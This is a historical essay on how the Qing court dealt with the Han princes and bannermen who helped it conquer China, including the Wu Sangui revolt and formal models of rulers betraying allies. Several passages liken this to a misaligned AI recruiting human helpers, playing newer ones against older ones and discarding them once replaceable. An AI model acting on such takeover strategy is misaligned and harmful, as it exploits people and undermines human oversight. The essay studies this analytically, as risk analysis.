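Wu had expected the court to keep him on, as the Ming had kept the Mu family, who governed Yunnan for generations and whose estate he had absorbed into his palace. When the order came, he consulted his closest followers, quietly readied men and horses, and blocked outgoing mail but let letters in. He received the emperor's envoys politely, put off his departure several times, and finally gave them a date. Three days before that date, in late December 1673, he killed the governor of Yunnan, imprisoned the officials who would not join him, and marched.

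### Did Kangxi expect a war?

Later writers often say that Kangxi struck first because he expected the princes to rebel whether or not he removed them. If he did think this, the removal was a pre-emptive attack on allies he already regarded as enemies.

The better evidence indicates that Kangxi expected the princes to obey. Wei Yuan gives two reasons for his decision to remove them. Kangxi feared that princes with settled domains and complete armies would grow too strong for the throne, and he trusted that there would be no trouble because Wu's son and Geng's younger brothers were living in Beijing.

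Kangxi described the decision himself when news came that his armies had taken Wu's capital. (*Three Impeachments* dates the speech to December 1680, but the city fell a year later.) In the translation given there, he said he had ordered the withdrawal without imagining that Wu would rebel after all the dynasty's favours to him. He named five officials who had supported it and said none of them had predicted a revolt. This version served Kangxi by blaming Wu's ingratitude for eight years of war. It also protected his advisers, since conservatives at court had earlier wanted the supporters of removal put to death. But it was unflattering to admit that he had misjudged the most powerful general in the empire.

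The court's actions in 1673 are better evidence of what Kangxi expected than anything he said afterwards. When Wu rebelled, two officials were in Guizhou collecting boats and horses for his journey north. They fled and took twelve days to reach Beijing, where the news caused panic. Kangxi sent cavalry to hold the towns on the Yangzi, in detachments of 3,000 men, only after the news arrived. If he had expected war, he would have had troops near Hunan before he ordered Wu's withdrawal. The historian Liu Fengyun also concludes that Kangxi did not expect war, based on the mission that went to arrange the withdrawal.

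### Could the court have avoided it?

Wu's preparations are consistent with planning a rebellion, but he would also have wanted horses, gunpowder and loyal officers if he meant only to keep Yunnan. Haenisch argues that Wu was building a power base for his family and fought only when he was about to lose it. If he had spent his years in Yunnan planning a national uprising, he would not have waited until he was past sixty, when his death could have ended a cause that depended on him.

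War in 1673 looks avoidable. Wu was 61 and Shang nearly 70, and the court already held Wu's son in Beijing. It could have left Wu alone and settled Yunnan's future when he died, which he did in 1678. But his officers, whose livelihoods also depended on the domain, might have chosen a successor themselves. Geng Jingzhong was still a young man, so waiting would have left the problem in Fujian unsolved for a long time.

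The court in effect began by removing the princes one at a time. It accepted Shang's resignation first, which frightened the others. Gradual removal may be less safe than it sounds, because the remaining allies learn from each dismissal what to expect. After Wu rebelled, Kangxi hurriedly told Shang and Geng to stay at their posts. Shang remained loyal, but Geng also rebelled.

A more generous settlement might have persuaded Shang. It is less likely to have satisfied Wu, who wanted to hold Yunnan as the Mu family had. Once Wu gave up his army, the court could have stopped paying any pension it had promised him. Formal models of pre-emptive revolt address this problem.

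On this evidence, the court moved first against princes who wanted to keep what it had given them. The princes had stopped being useful, but they were also expensive, and their armies might threaten a later emperor even if they did not threaten this one. The case therefore supports the claim that rulers turn on powerful allies once they are strong enough to, more than the claim that they discard anyone they no longer need.

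### From Yunnan to the Yangzi

Wu's revolt spread mainly because officials and commanders changed sides. The governor of Guizhou joined him, as did the senior generals of Guizhou and Yunnan. The governor-general of both provinces tried to resist, but his troops refused to obey, and rebels caught and killed him as he fled. In early 1674 the main towns of Hunan fell within about two months. The officers left in charge of Changsha handed it over, and the Manchu cavalry that had reached the Yangzi did not dare advance.

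Sichuan's leading officials surrendered the province to Wu. In Guangxi, Sun Yanling, who had married Kong Youde's daughter and commanded what remained of Kong's troops, joined the revolt. Geng Jingzhong rebelled next in Fujian and imprisoned the governor-general, Fan Chengmo, who refused to take part. Fan was a son of Hong Taiji's adviser Fan Wencheng. Within a few months the Qing had lost six provinces.

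Wu then stopped at the Yangzi. His men dug three lines of trenches at Yuezhou, the town guarding the passage from Hunan's great lake to the river, and drove stakes into the lake's mouth to block ships. Haenisch takes the stakes as a sign that Wu had decided not to cross. The Dalai Lama wrote to Kangxi suggesting that he spare Wu's life if Wu asked for mercy, and otherwise cede territory and end the war. Kangxi refused angrily. Larson writes that Wu urged the emperor to leave China and return to Manchuria, and that Kangxi had Wu's son executed in reply. Holding the son hostage had not prevented the revolt, and by killing him the court lost one of the few things it could still offer Wu.

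Haenisch judged that the Qing were in the most danger at the end of 1674, in the northwest. Moro, one of the ministers who had pressed for the removal, was leading an army from Shaanxi into Sichuan. Rebels had cut his supply routes, and Wang Fuchen, the provincial commander, already resented him. Wang stirred up about 2,000 soldiers over the lack of provisions, and they killed Moro and defected to Wu. Moro's own troops were all Green Standard soldiers, who fled or joined the mutiny, and the Manchu cavalry that was supposed to follow him was late. Wu sent silver to feast Wang's men, and during 1675 the Qing lost control of most of eastern Gansu and much of northern Shaanxi.

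In Guangdong, Shang Kexi fought for the emperor until the spring of 1676, when his son Shang Zhixin imprisoned him and joined Wu. Shang Kexi died later that year. The court documents that Haenisch cites show that he was still alive when his son rebelled, although in some accounts the son inherited first.

### The turn of the war

The rebel coalition began to fail in 1676. Kangxi put Tuhai, who had strongly opposed letting Shang Kexi withdraw, in charge of the northwest. Tuhai defeated Wang outside the city of Pingliang, seized a hill overlooking it, cut its supply road and shelled it until Wang surrendered. The court then sent Wang's men to fight Wu in Hunan. Geng Jingzhong surrendered later in 1676 and Shang Zhixin in 1677.

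Manchu commanders did less well against Wu himself. In 1676 a Qing prince attacked Changsha, and Wu hurried back to defend it, which left his river positions thinly held. Kangxi ordered two armies across the Yangzi. They won some early fights, but then one of the princes commanding them lost a fight and took his army back across the river, blaming the heat and damp. Wei Yuan believed that if the Qing armies had kept up the pursuit, they would have taken several towns in the first attack.

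Commanders' reports of enemy numbers are not always reliable. When Wu sent a force to relieve the town of Ji'an, the Manchu prince Labu put it at 30,000 to 40,000 men. Wei Yuan gives 9,000, and Haenisch thinks Labu was frightened and exaggerated. Labu sent 20,000 men after the force as it withdrew. Wei Yuan writes that Wu's troops beat them repeatedly, and Labu himself reported three defeats.

Wu had perhaps 140,000 men in Hunan at his peak, half of them facing the Yangzi and half around Changsha. This was more than all three princes had commanded in peacetime, because other troops had come over to him and he had conscripted native soldiers. But his allies were drifting away, and in 1677 he ordered attacks on two of them, Shang Zhixin and Sun Yanling. He proclaimed himself emperor in 1678 and died a few months later, leaving his title to his grandson Wu Shifan.

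The Qing recovered Hunan after Wu Sangui's death and Sichuan in 1680. In 1681 three Qing armies closed on Kunming, Wu's capital. Wu Shifan killed himself, and the city surrendered the next day.

### Han troops against Han princes

Most of the soldiers who won this war for the Manchus were Han. By one common estimate, the Qing had 400,000 Green Standard soldiers and either 150,000 or 200,000 bannermen, some of whom were Hanjun. Another estimate puts the Han troops from the north alone at more than 900,000. That seems too high for regular soldiers alone, since the whole Green Standard Army probably had about 600,000 men in the mid-eighteenth century. It may include temporary recruits or porters. Even by the lower estimate, Green Standard soldiers outnumbered bannermen by at least two to one.

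Han troops loyal to the Qing did much of the hardest fighting. In the northwest the Qing generally put Green Standard infantry in front and held bannermen in reserve. When Wang Fuchen rebelled, four Han generals in Gansu (Zhang Yong, Sun Sike, Wang Jinbao and Chen Fu) executed the rebels' messengers and forwarded the rebels' proclamations to Beijing. Kangxi gave Zhang Yong very wide powers, and his men retook several of the lost towns. Wang Jinbao and another Han general, Zhao Liangdong, led the recovery of Sichuan while the Manchu forces there handled supplies. Zhao's troops were the first to break into Kunming.

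Kangxi took a considerable risk by relying on Green Standard soldiers. Wang Fuchen's men had been Green Standard soldiers too, and they rebelled. Chen Fu's own troops murdered him in 1675. But the court had no other army large enough, and enough of the Green Standard soldiers stayed loyal for the Qing to win. Manchu princes kept most of the highest commands, whether or not they were good generals.

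The princes probably assumed, as many people did in 1673, that the Manchus could not hold the south without them. The Manchus needed Han soldiers, but not these princes, and they could use newer Han allies against older ones. An AI could do the same with its human helpers, so their safety would depend on how easily it could replace them.

### Why Wu could not lead the Han

Wu appealed to Han resentment of foreign rule. He told people to let their hair grow, abandoning the shaved forehead and braid that the Manchus required, and he changed the style of dress. But he lacked a cause. According to Wei Yuan, he would have liked to act as the heir of the Ming, but he had hunted the last Ming claimant into Burma. Tradition holds that Wu had him strangled, though one biography that Haenisch used says the claimant died in captivity. Either way, Wu could hardly restore a dynasty he had helped destroy.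 Instead, he called himself the general of a national uprising and announced a new dynasty, the Zhou.

Accounts differ on how much support Wu won. Larson writes that many Chinese backed the rebels, some because they saw the Manchus as foreigners and others out of fear, while many more tried to avoid taking sides. Other accounts stress that most Han soldiers and most of the educated elite stayed with the Qing. These views are easier to reconcile because those who changed sides in 1674 were largely governors, generals and garrison officers. Wei Yuan says that most of the empire's provincial generals belonged to Wu's following. Such men could hand over a walled town in a day, so Wu could gain territory quickly whether or not the people living there supported him.

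Wu Sangui's partners also made it harder to present the revolt as patriotic. Geng and Shang were princes because their families had conquered the south for the Manchus, and both had made themselves unpopular there, Geng through heavy taxes and Shang through cruelty. Zheng Jing, whose family had fought the Qing from Taiwan for years, landed troops in Fujian and joined the war, but the allies never managed to act together.

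Wu's years of service to the Qing had left him with few people to turn to when they moved against him. Someone who knowingly helped a misaligned AI against other people could end up in much the same position, because the people best able to protect him later would include some he had harmed. A helper who could show that he had acted unknowingly would have a better claim to forgiveness.

### Whom the court punished

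| Person | Conduct | Treatment by the court |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Yingxiong, Wu's son | Lived in Beijing as a hostage | Imprisoned him when his father rebelled, then executed him |
| Geng Jingzhong | Rebelled in 1674, surrendered in 1676 | Restored his rank, then executed him in 1682 |
| Shang Zhixin | Rebelled in 1676, surrendered in 1677 | Restored his rank, then ordered him to kill himself in 1680 |
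| Shang Kexi | Stayed loyal until his death | Paid for his funeral and tomb, but abolished his domain |
| Shang Zhilong, his son | Had married an imperial princess | Gave his household three companies in the Hanjun |

*Chinese Bannermen in the Late Qing* (Hosoya 2009) traces what happened to the families. The court wiped out Wu's family because he had led the revolt, but it was much more selective with the Shangs. Shang Kexi had 32 sons, according to the family genealogy, and the court put four of them to death, including Shang Zhixin. It enslaved those four sons' households and struck them from the family register, then pardoned the households in 1702. The other 28 branches survived.

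The loyal father received exceptional honours. In 1680 Kangxi sent Shang Zhilong to Guangdong to bring home the coffin and granted 8,000 taels for the funeral. Two companies of men looked after the tomb, a privilege that no other family outside the imperial clan enjoyed. In 1683 the court formed five more companies in Beijing from the Shangs and their followers. A later land record lists 2,524 men in them, each with thirty mu, a little under two hectares. Members of the Geng family, their soldiers and Kong Youde's people also entered the Hanjun, and all three families remained bannermen until the dynasty fell.

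Being in Beijing when the revolt began probably helped the relatives of the lesser rebels, who could show that they had taken no part, though it did not save Wu Yingxiong. Marriage into the imperial family also helped, and Hosoya thinks it was one reason the court placed the Shang and Geng companies in the three banners under the emperor's own command. These men kept a living and a respectable rank. They lost their province and private army, as did the relatives of the prince who had never rebelled.

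The deaths of Geng and Shang Zhixin come closest to what a helper of a misaligned AI might fear. The court took both men back while Wu was still undefeated and it wanted them to stop fighting. It killed Shang when the war was nearly over and Geng after it had ended. Shang had been specifically accused: one of his own officers, Zhang Yongxiang, travelled to Beijing with some others in 1680 to denounce him. Both men had also rebelled, so neither was a faithful servant betrayed. But they had surrendered on terms, and the court kept those terms for about as long as it needed the two men.

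The court was more forgiving towards people who had skills but no territory. In 1685 it sent 500 men who had served the Zheng family to fight the Russians at Albazin on the Amur River. One of Wu's former generals was among their leaders. *Three Impeachments* notes that the court relied on the Hanjun to supervise the reoccupied south.

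## What population and office records show about who was removed

In 1683, two years after the fall of Kunming, the court made its last large addition to the Hanjun, taking in soldiers who had served the southern princes. That same year the Kangxi emperor accused the Han bannermen in provincial posts of bringing crowds of servants with them, living wastefully and thinking only of their own fortunes. He warned that the law would make no exception for them. Over the next hundred years the court gave Hanjun men fewer high offices and then moved many of their families out of the banners. How fairly the word "discarded" describes this depends on how many people the court removed, who they were and what they lost.

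### Who governed the provinces

The clearest records are those of the governors-general, who held the highest post outside the capital and usually supervised two provinces. *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty* (Chu and Saywell 1984) lists 504 of them: 222 Han without banner status, 166 Manchus, 103 Hanjun and 13 Mongols. The Hanjun were a fifth of the total, but most of their appointments came early. From 1644 to 1661, they filled 32 of the 37 provincial governor-generalships.

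The court had few candidates other than Hanjun for provincial posts. Manchus dominated the central government, while Han without banner status made up 96.6 per cent of county magistrates, so the throne wanted reliable men at the level between them. Most Manchus still lacked the language and experience. Manchu nobles were also a political risk, because they belonged to rival factions and might have brought their quarrels into the provinces. Hanjun officials spoke Chinese, and after helping to conquer the country they had no real alternative to supporting the court.

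Both alternatives to the Hanjun, Chinese scholars and Manchus, then improved. In 1679 Kangxi held a special examination for scholars who had refused to serve the Manchus, and 40 of the 50 who passed came from Jiangsu and Zhejiang, the stronghold of the Ming loyalists. Meanwhile, a generation of Manchus had grown up with some knowledge of Chinese government. By 1685, after the southern war had ended and the Qing had taken Taiwan, the court had begun to appoint fewer Hanjun.

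Hanjun men received 77.6 per cent of new appointments as governor-general in the dynasty's first decades. By 1704–22, Manchus were the largest group of appointees. The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1723 to 1735 and distrusted the Manchu factions, appointed 17 Han, 12 Hanjun and 10 Manchus as governors-general. Under his successor, Qianlong, more than half of the new appointees were Manchus and only about a tenth were Hanjun. Han without banner status received most of the appointments from 1796 onwards.

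An edict of 1742 explains part of the change. It states that Manchus had not previously served as prefects or magistrates because there were only enough qualified men for the capital, but that a hundred years of instruction had produced many more. According to Chu and Saywell, more Manchus became prefects under Qianlong than in seven other Qing reigns combined. The Hanjun had been valuable as intermediaries, but the court needed them less once Manchus could do the work and educated Han would do it willingly. An AI's first human intermediaries might similarly lose their value if the system learned to deal with institutions directly or if those institutions began to cooperate with it openly.

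The emperors blamed the Hanjun's conduct. In 1701 Kangxi wrote that Han outside the banners usually made better governors, because Han bannermen spent too much and harmed the people. One Han official complained to him that they behaved like a family's private possessions and never dared to disagree with their master. Their obedience had been an advantage in the 1640s, but now it counted against them. Officials like this one were competing for the same posts, so their complaints are not neutral evidence, but the corruption may have been real. Kangxi's criticism and the end of the fighting came in the same few years, so the timing does not show whether the Hanjun were removed for their conduct or because the fighting had ended.

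The records show little sign of a purge, however. Hanjun governors-general averaged three years and eleven months in each post, compared with about two years and eight months for Manchus and for other Han. Almost 45 per cent of them served as governor-general more than once, compared with about a third of the other two groups. The gap in tenure partly reflects the early decades, when Hanjun held most of the posts and appointments were generally longer. Still, the figures suggest that the group declined mainly because the court chose other people when posts fell vacant. The court never stopped appointing Hanjun altogether. In 1911, the dynasty's last full year, two Hanjun brothers, Zhao Erxun and Zhao Erfeng, were governors-general of the northeast and Sichuan respectively.

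The best-known count is Kessler (1969), *Ethnic Composition of Provincial Leadership During the Ch'ing Dynasty*, which also covers governors, the officials in charge of single provinces. *Manchus and Han* uses Kessler's figures to put bannermen at 57 per cent of governors-general and 48.4 per cent of governors over the whole dynasty. After 1851 the shares fell to 34.6 and 22.2 per cent, which was still far out of proportion to the banners' share of China's population, about one per cent. These figures combine Manchus, Mongols and Hanjun, so they cannot show when the Hanjun share of posts fell.

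### How many left the banners

The removals from the banners affected far more people than the changes in high office. According to figures credited to the historian Liu Xiaomeng, the Han made up about 72 per cent of the banner population in 1723, or more than 440,000 people, and 43 per cent in 1796.

The first percentage includes Han bondservants as well as the Hanjun, and many of those bondservants belonged to Manchu banners through their masters. Lists of the capital banners from 1720 give about 197,000 Hanjun, 148,000 Manchus and 42,000 Mongols, which would make the Hanjun 51 per cent. The 1723 figures probably count only adult men. If 440,000 people were 72 per cent of the banners, the whole population would have been about 610,000, yet Elliott estimates that the banners already had 300,000 to 500,000 adult men in 1644.

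The Han share fell from 72 to 43 per cent partly because the Manchu and Mongol population was growing, so the percentages alone are not enough to calculate how many men left. Growth could explain the whole fall only if the number of Manchus and Mongols had more than tripled while the number of Han stayed the same. The number of Han men on the registers fell by about 180,000 if the Manchu and Mongol population doubled, and by about 310,000 if it did not grow at all. In either case, a large part of the Han banner population disappeared from the rolls.

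The process began in 1742 with an order from Qianlong that covered Hanjun families who had joined after the conquest began in 1644, including former followers of the southern princes, but spared the old families of Liaodong. At first the court mainly let people choose to leave, but in the 1750s it began forcing them out. The Fairbank Center's *Zhao Quan Adds a Salary* describes this second phase as an attempt to expel most Han from the provincial garrisons, but not from Beijing or Manchuria. Location therefore mattered as well as ancestry, and it helps explain how the Shang, Geng and Kong families, whose companies were in Beijing, remained bannermen until the dynasty fell.

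By the late Qing, according to *Manchus and Han*, the only garrisons outside the capital that still had Hanjun soldiers were in Guangzhou, Fuzhou and the northeast. The Hanjun made up 31.8 per cent of the troops in the capital but only about 20 per cent of the whole banner force.

### What a family lost by leaving

A soldier who left the banners lost a good income. The standard wage for an ordinary cavalryman in the capital was 36 taels of silver a year plus a grain allowance, and banner pay was at least twice that of the Green Standard Army. Banner soldiers also received grants for weddings and funerals, and their widows drew half their stipend. Bannermen could take easier examinations for government posts. A court could sentence a bannerman to a whipping and a period in a wooden collar for an offence that would have sent a civilian into exile. However, Qiu (2024) notes in *Ethnic Boundaries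 and Identity Fluidity of Bannermen and Civilians* that some historians think the legal gap was smaller than this suggests, especially after Yongzheng's reign.

In return, those who left the banners gained some freedom. Bannermen could be soldiers, officials or farmers, but could not engage in trade. A bannerman in a provincial garrison needed permission to travel more than twenty li, about seven miles. A man with no post and no prospect of one had to follow these rules even though he earned nothing from his banner status. Chu and Saywell report that many Hanjun tried to leave voluntarily, some to become civilians and others, mostly officers, to transfer to the Green Standard Army.

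Other families regretted losing their place in the banners. Zhao Quan, whose story gives the Fairbank Center's essay its title, was descended from banner people in Guangzhou. Around 1800 he wanted to get his son into the banners, where a soldier seldom fought and was paid well. The court had not persecuted families like his, but some were still trying to get back in about fifty years later.

### Money or ethnicity?

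The usual explanation for the expulsions is financial. The number of paid posts in the banners stayed roughly fixed while the families kept growing. The genealogy of one northeastern banner family, the Guan, lists 230 men over eight generations, of whom 24 became soldiers and seven officials. The rest had to live on farming or a relative's pay. Qing emperors cancelled bannermen's debts, bought back their mortgaged land and created extra posts for reservists, but bannermen kept falling back into poverty.

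The court gave the removed Hanjun's posts to Manchu and Mongol bannermen from Beijing. Much of the pay moved from Han families to Manchu and Mongol ones, so the court probably saved less money than the word "demobilisation" implies. Financial pressure explains why the court wanted to remove somebody, but not why it chose the Hanjun.

A second explanation is that the court wanted a sharper line between the banners and the Han. Two other groups in the banners had also joined late. The New Manchus were northeastern peoples whom the Qing enrolled after 1644, and the New Mongols also joined after the invasion. Neither group suffered a comparable expulsion, though both should have been at risk if joining late was enough for a family to lose its place. The comparison is imperfect because the court had settled many of the New Manchus on the Amur to hold off the Russians and still needed them there.

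Ethnicity alone does not explain the removals either, since the Old Hanjun stayed. Porter, a historian of the banners, describes bannermen as a "service elite", a hereditary caste of several peoples whose privileges depended on serving the court, and rejects the view that the banners existed to maintain Manchu solidarity. The Old Hanjun's long survival fits this description. The expulsions suggest that when the court could not support everyone, it treated some servants' claims as stronger than others. New Hanjun families, who were both Han and late to join, had the weakest claims.

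The reserved offices in Beijing point to a similar ranking, in which Hanjun men who kept their status were still far from equal to Manchus. The Qing set aside 1,559 posts in the main central agencies for bannermen, but only 108 of these, about seven per cent, were for Hanjun. That was roughly a third of the Hanjun share of the late Qing banner force.

### The Han army outside the banners

The court kept the Green Standard Army for more than two centuries. The army cost less than the banners and did police work that the Manchus could not have done themselves. The court also made the army very hard for any one official to control. In 1662, when the last Ming claimant died, the court took troops away from the provincial governors. It gave them troops again when Wu Sangui rebelled and reduced the numbers after the war.

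A governor-general nominally commanded all the Green Standard troops in his provinces, but he had only a small force of his own. He had to send orders to the rest through a provincial commander-in-chief, who had a larger force and could write to the emperor without telling the governor-general. In most provinces the governor-general could appoint only lieutenants and sublieutenants by himself, and even in peacetime he needed the emperor's approval to deploy troops. These rules protected the throne from ambitious Han generals, and may also have protected the army, because they gave the court less reason to fear it.

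The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that began in 1851, exposed the weakness of the Green Standard Army. The court had to rely on new forces that Han provincial leaders raised and paid for. The largest, Zeng Guofan's Hunan Army, had 120,000 men. Even then, the court did not abolish the Green Standard Army.

The officers who left were mostly bannermen, who supervised the army for the court. *Trends and Patterns in the Banner Affiliation and Qualifications...* (Chen and Campbell, 2024) follows the army's officers through 73 editions of a government roster. The share of bannermen among middle-ranking officers fell by nearly 30 per cent, while their share of the lower ranks never reached eight per cent. More than 60 per cent of the officers had started as ordinary soldiers. Chen and Campbell attribute the changes mainly to the Taiping war and new military policies, and regard the bannermen's withdrawal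 as a sign that the court had failed to keep control of military power.

### Individual careers and later reputations

The fates of prominent defectors varied more than the group figures suggest. Fan Wencheng, Hong Taiji's adviser, retired in 1654, and when he died in 1666 the court honoured him with an official burial and a memorial stone. Hong Chengchou, the former Ming commander, directed the war in the southwest until his health failed. He had helped to win most of southern China, but received only a low-ranking hereditary title when he retired in 1661. He died peacefully in 1665. Wu Sangui had received a far larger reward, but his family died violently.

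Zheng Zhilong fared worst of the three men who surrendered with something to offer after 1640. He was a merchant and former pirate who controlled the sea off Fujian, and he surrendered to the Qing in 1646 in the hope of high office. The Qing took him to Beijing, but his son Zheng Chenggong, known in Europe as Koxinga, kept the fleet and went on fighting. The court treated Zhilong well while it thought he might persuade his son to surrender, imprisoned him when negotiations failed, and executed him in 1661. Because he had left his ships behind, his usefulness depended on what his son decided. An ally who was harmless himself could still be in danger if his relatives were a threat to the Qing.

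A defector could also lose his reputation long after his death. In 1776 Qianlong ordered his historians to put officials who had served both the Ming and the Qing into a separate set of biographies, under a heading that marked them as disloyal. Hong Chengchou and Li Yongfang were among them. Around the same time he honoured Ming officials who had died resisting his ancestors. The dynasty no longer needed to attract defectors, but it needed its officials to believe that a minister should never change masters. Two years later Qianlong had the biographies divided into two grades, ranking men like Hong and Li, who had served the Qing well, above those who had contributed little.

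The punishment was symbolic and did not undo what the men had received in their lifetimes, but it went against the standard by which the Qing had recruited them. The Qianlong emperor condemned Ming officers for recognising the rising power, which his great-great-grandfather Hong Taiji had praised them for doing.

### Gaps in the registers

Registers show a person's legal status, which did not always match how that person lived. Qiu studied families around Beijing who had put themselves and often their land under the banners after 1644. Some civilians later passed as bannermen to get land, and some bannermen passed as civilians to improve their chances of promotion. A family could also leave the Hanjun by moving up to the Manchu banners, as Tong Yangxing's kin asked to do. If the court granted such a request, the Hanjun total fell even though nobody had been forced out.

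Lists of officials name the men the court appointed but not those it passed over, and Hanjun seem to have lost high office mainly by being passed over. The early evidence is also thin. Chu and Saywell found complete biographical details for only 14.6 per cent of the Hanjun governors-general, compared with 37.8 per cent of the Han.

### Which allies were most at risk?

| Group | Joined | Independent power | Usefulness after the conquest | Fate |
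|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early advisers, such as Fan Wencheng | 1618 to the 1630s | None | High while Manchus were learning to govern | Kept their honours |
| Old Hanjun | Before 1644 | Little | Declined as other officials became available | Lost most high offices but kept banner status |
| New Hanjun | From 1644 to the 1680s | Little | Declined once Manchus and Mongols could fill their posts | Many lost banner status |
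| Green Standard Army | From 1644 | Little, because the court divided its command | High until the 1850s | Survived for over two centuries |
| Han county magistrates | From 1644 | Little | High throughout | Kept nearly all their posts |
| Southern princes | 1633–44 | Armies and territory | Low after 1662 | Lost their domains; the court killed several of the family members who rebelled |
| Zheng Zhilong | 1646 | His family kept a fleet | Ended when his son would not surrender | The court executed him |

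Independent power is the best predictor of violent removal. Everyone in the table who had an army or fleet behind him after 1662, or whose family did, lost his position, including the loyal Shang Kexi. The court did not kill any of the other groups for no longer being needed. This pattern rests on very few cases, and the princes' fates were closely connected, since the removal of one helped to provoke the others.

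Replaceability is a better guide to the milder losses. Hanjun governors and garrison soldiers lost jobs when the court found other people to fill them, while county magistrates, whom it could not replace, kept theirs. But this explanation becomes circular if we infer that a group was useful from the fact that it survived. The Old Hanjun are an exception. By 1750 the court could have done without most of them, but it kept them in the banners, probably because their families had served the dynasty since before it took Beijing.

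Most of the losses also came late. The soldiers the court expelled in the 1750s were largely descendants of the original recruits, who had died with their status intact. The Manchus needed about forty years to produce enough administrators to replace the Hanjun in high office, and about a century to fill the lower posts. People who helped an AI could not count on a similar delay, because the AI might stop needing them well within their lifetimes.

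## Formal models of why rulers drop the allies who raised them

Wu Sangui could not have relied on a pension from the court once he had given up his army. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes a promise if its maker will later gain by breaking it and no one can hold him to it. Researchers can use mathematical models of the problem to work out when a betrayal, or a revolt to forestall one, makes sense for people who are not unusually greedy or suspicious. The models cannot show how often rulers betray their allies.

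### Why an ally might fight while he still can

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should almost always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each side knows its own strength and determination better than the other does, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The commitment problem is a separate reason, and it can cause a war even when neither side has secrets.

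Fearon imagines two states that repeatedly divide something valuable while one of them grows stronger. Each year the rising state makes a demand. The other accepts it or goes to war, and the winner of a war controls the division from then on. Once the rising state is strong, it will demand so much that its rival barely prefers accepting to fighting. The rival foresees this and attacks at once if nothing it could gain in the meantime would make up for the later loss. It attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. It need not think badly of the other government, since any government in that position would have a reason to revise the terms.

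*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups. Bargaining is bound to fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as much as its size.

### A worked example

Suppose a ruler and his ally both want a stake worth S = 100, such as the future income of a province. A war would destroy a fifth of it (d = 0.2) and leave 80 for the winner. The ally's chance of winning a war is p1 = 0.4 today but will be only p2 = 0.1 tomorrow. The ruler can hand over at most T = 20 today, from other funds.

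By fighting today, the ally can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. If he waits, fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 80 = 8 to him, so a ruler who sets the terms tomorrow need offer him no more than 8. To keep the peace, the ruler would have to make up the difference of 24 today. He has only 20, so the ally revolts. In general, the ally fights now if

(p1 − p2)(1 − d)S > T.

If the ally's chance falls only to 0.2, the left side is 16 and the deal holds. With these numbers, the deal fails once the ally's chance tomorrow drops below 0.15.

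The revolt leaves both men worse off than a deal could. The ruler can expect only 0.6 × 80 = 48 from a war. Paying 20 today and 15 tomorrow would leave him with 65 and give the ally 35. But when tomorrow comes, he will gain 7 by paying 8 instead of 15. The ally knows this, so he won't trust a promise to pay 15.

The result depends on who sets the terms tomorrow. Fearon lets the rising side set them, as the example does. Powell considers the most that the stronger side would concede before it preferred to fight. The ruler could expect 72 from a war tomorrow, so he would give up as much as 28 to avoid one. An ally who could hold out for all of that would get 20 + 28 = 48 by waiting, and would not revolt. A retired general living in the capital would be unlikely to get that much, but a prince who still had some troops might.

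A slow decline can also keep the peace. If the ally's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.25 and only later to 0.1, he loses 12 at each step. The ruler can make up that loss each time, provided he has a new 20 to spend. The ally ends up just as weak, but revolt is never his best choice. The Hanjun lost their high offices over several decades in much this way, though they also had little independent power to resist with.

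### How well the model fits 1673

The order to leave Yunnan would have taken away both Wu's army and his revenue. Powell discusses disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. The two sides can keep bargaining if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but war becomes possible if a single concession shifts it abruptly. If the side demanding the change also sets the terms, even a small jump in the chance of winning can cause a war between patient opponents. If the other side sets the terms, war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the jump must be at least a quarter. Nobody knows what Wu's chances were in 1673, but losing his whole army would probably have changed them enough to meet either condition.

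The limit on what the ruler can pay is harder to match to the history. The court could have offered Wu plenty of silver, but he wanted a hereditary domain, which no advance payment could guarantee.

The timing also fits the model poorly, because Wu's value to the court fell after the last Ming claimant died in 1662, yet he did not rebel for another eleven years. His position may have declined slowly enough to be tolerable, or he may have expected the court to leave him alone. The model also takes the ally's decline as given, whereas in 1673 the emperor's order would have caused most of it.

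Fearon's other explanation, poor information, fits the outbreak at least as well. Wu concealed his willingness to fight by offering to retire, and Kangxi might have refused the offer if he had known.

Poor information is a less convincing explanation for why the war lasted eight years. Powell cites Fearon's argument that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and determination. By then the rebels' main difficulty may have been that they could not trust any terms the court offered. The court later executed Shang Zhixin and Geng Jingzhong, which suggests the rebels were right to distrust it.

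In another of Powell's explanations for war, a ruler attacks because guarding against a rival forever would cost more than defeating him. President Eisenhower wondered in 1953 whether the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war. Kangxi's officials also complained about expense, but most of the money they complained about paid the princes' own soldiers, not troops to guard against them. Kangxi also did not think he was choosing war.

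### Loyalty, competence and stable coalitions

The war models treat the ally as a given. Other models ask which allies a ruler would pick and which he would keep.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who appoints a vizier, or chief minister, who might betray him to an enemy. An able vizier can tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he knows when treason would pay. A mediocre vizier can't, so he is safer to employ. In the model, dictators, especially insecure ones, give up competence to get loyalty. Pay and punishment do not fully solve the problem, because the dictator may break his promise of a reward and can punish treason only if he survives it. One of the two economists, writing about the model in The Moscow Times (*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, 2013), describes it as a toy model, useful for a rough idea of how things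 work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

The Qing followed this logic only in part. Kangxi kept Manchu princes in high command even when they fought badly, but he seems to have valued ability more when the dynasty was in serious danger, as his reliance on Zhang Yong in the northwest suggests.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study which groups can rule together when a strong enough part of the group can expel the rest and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Each person wants first to stay in the group, and then to have as large a share of power as possible. Suppose three men have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total strength can expel the others. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker man foresees this and refuses to help expel the third, so all three stay.

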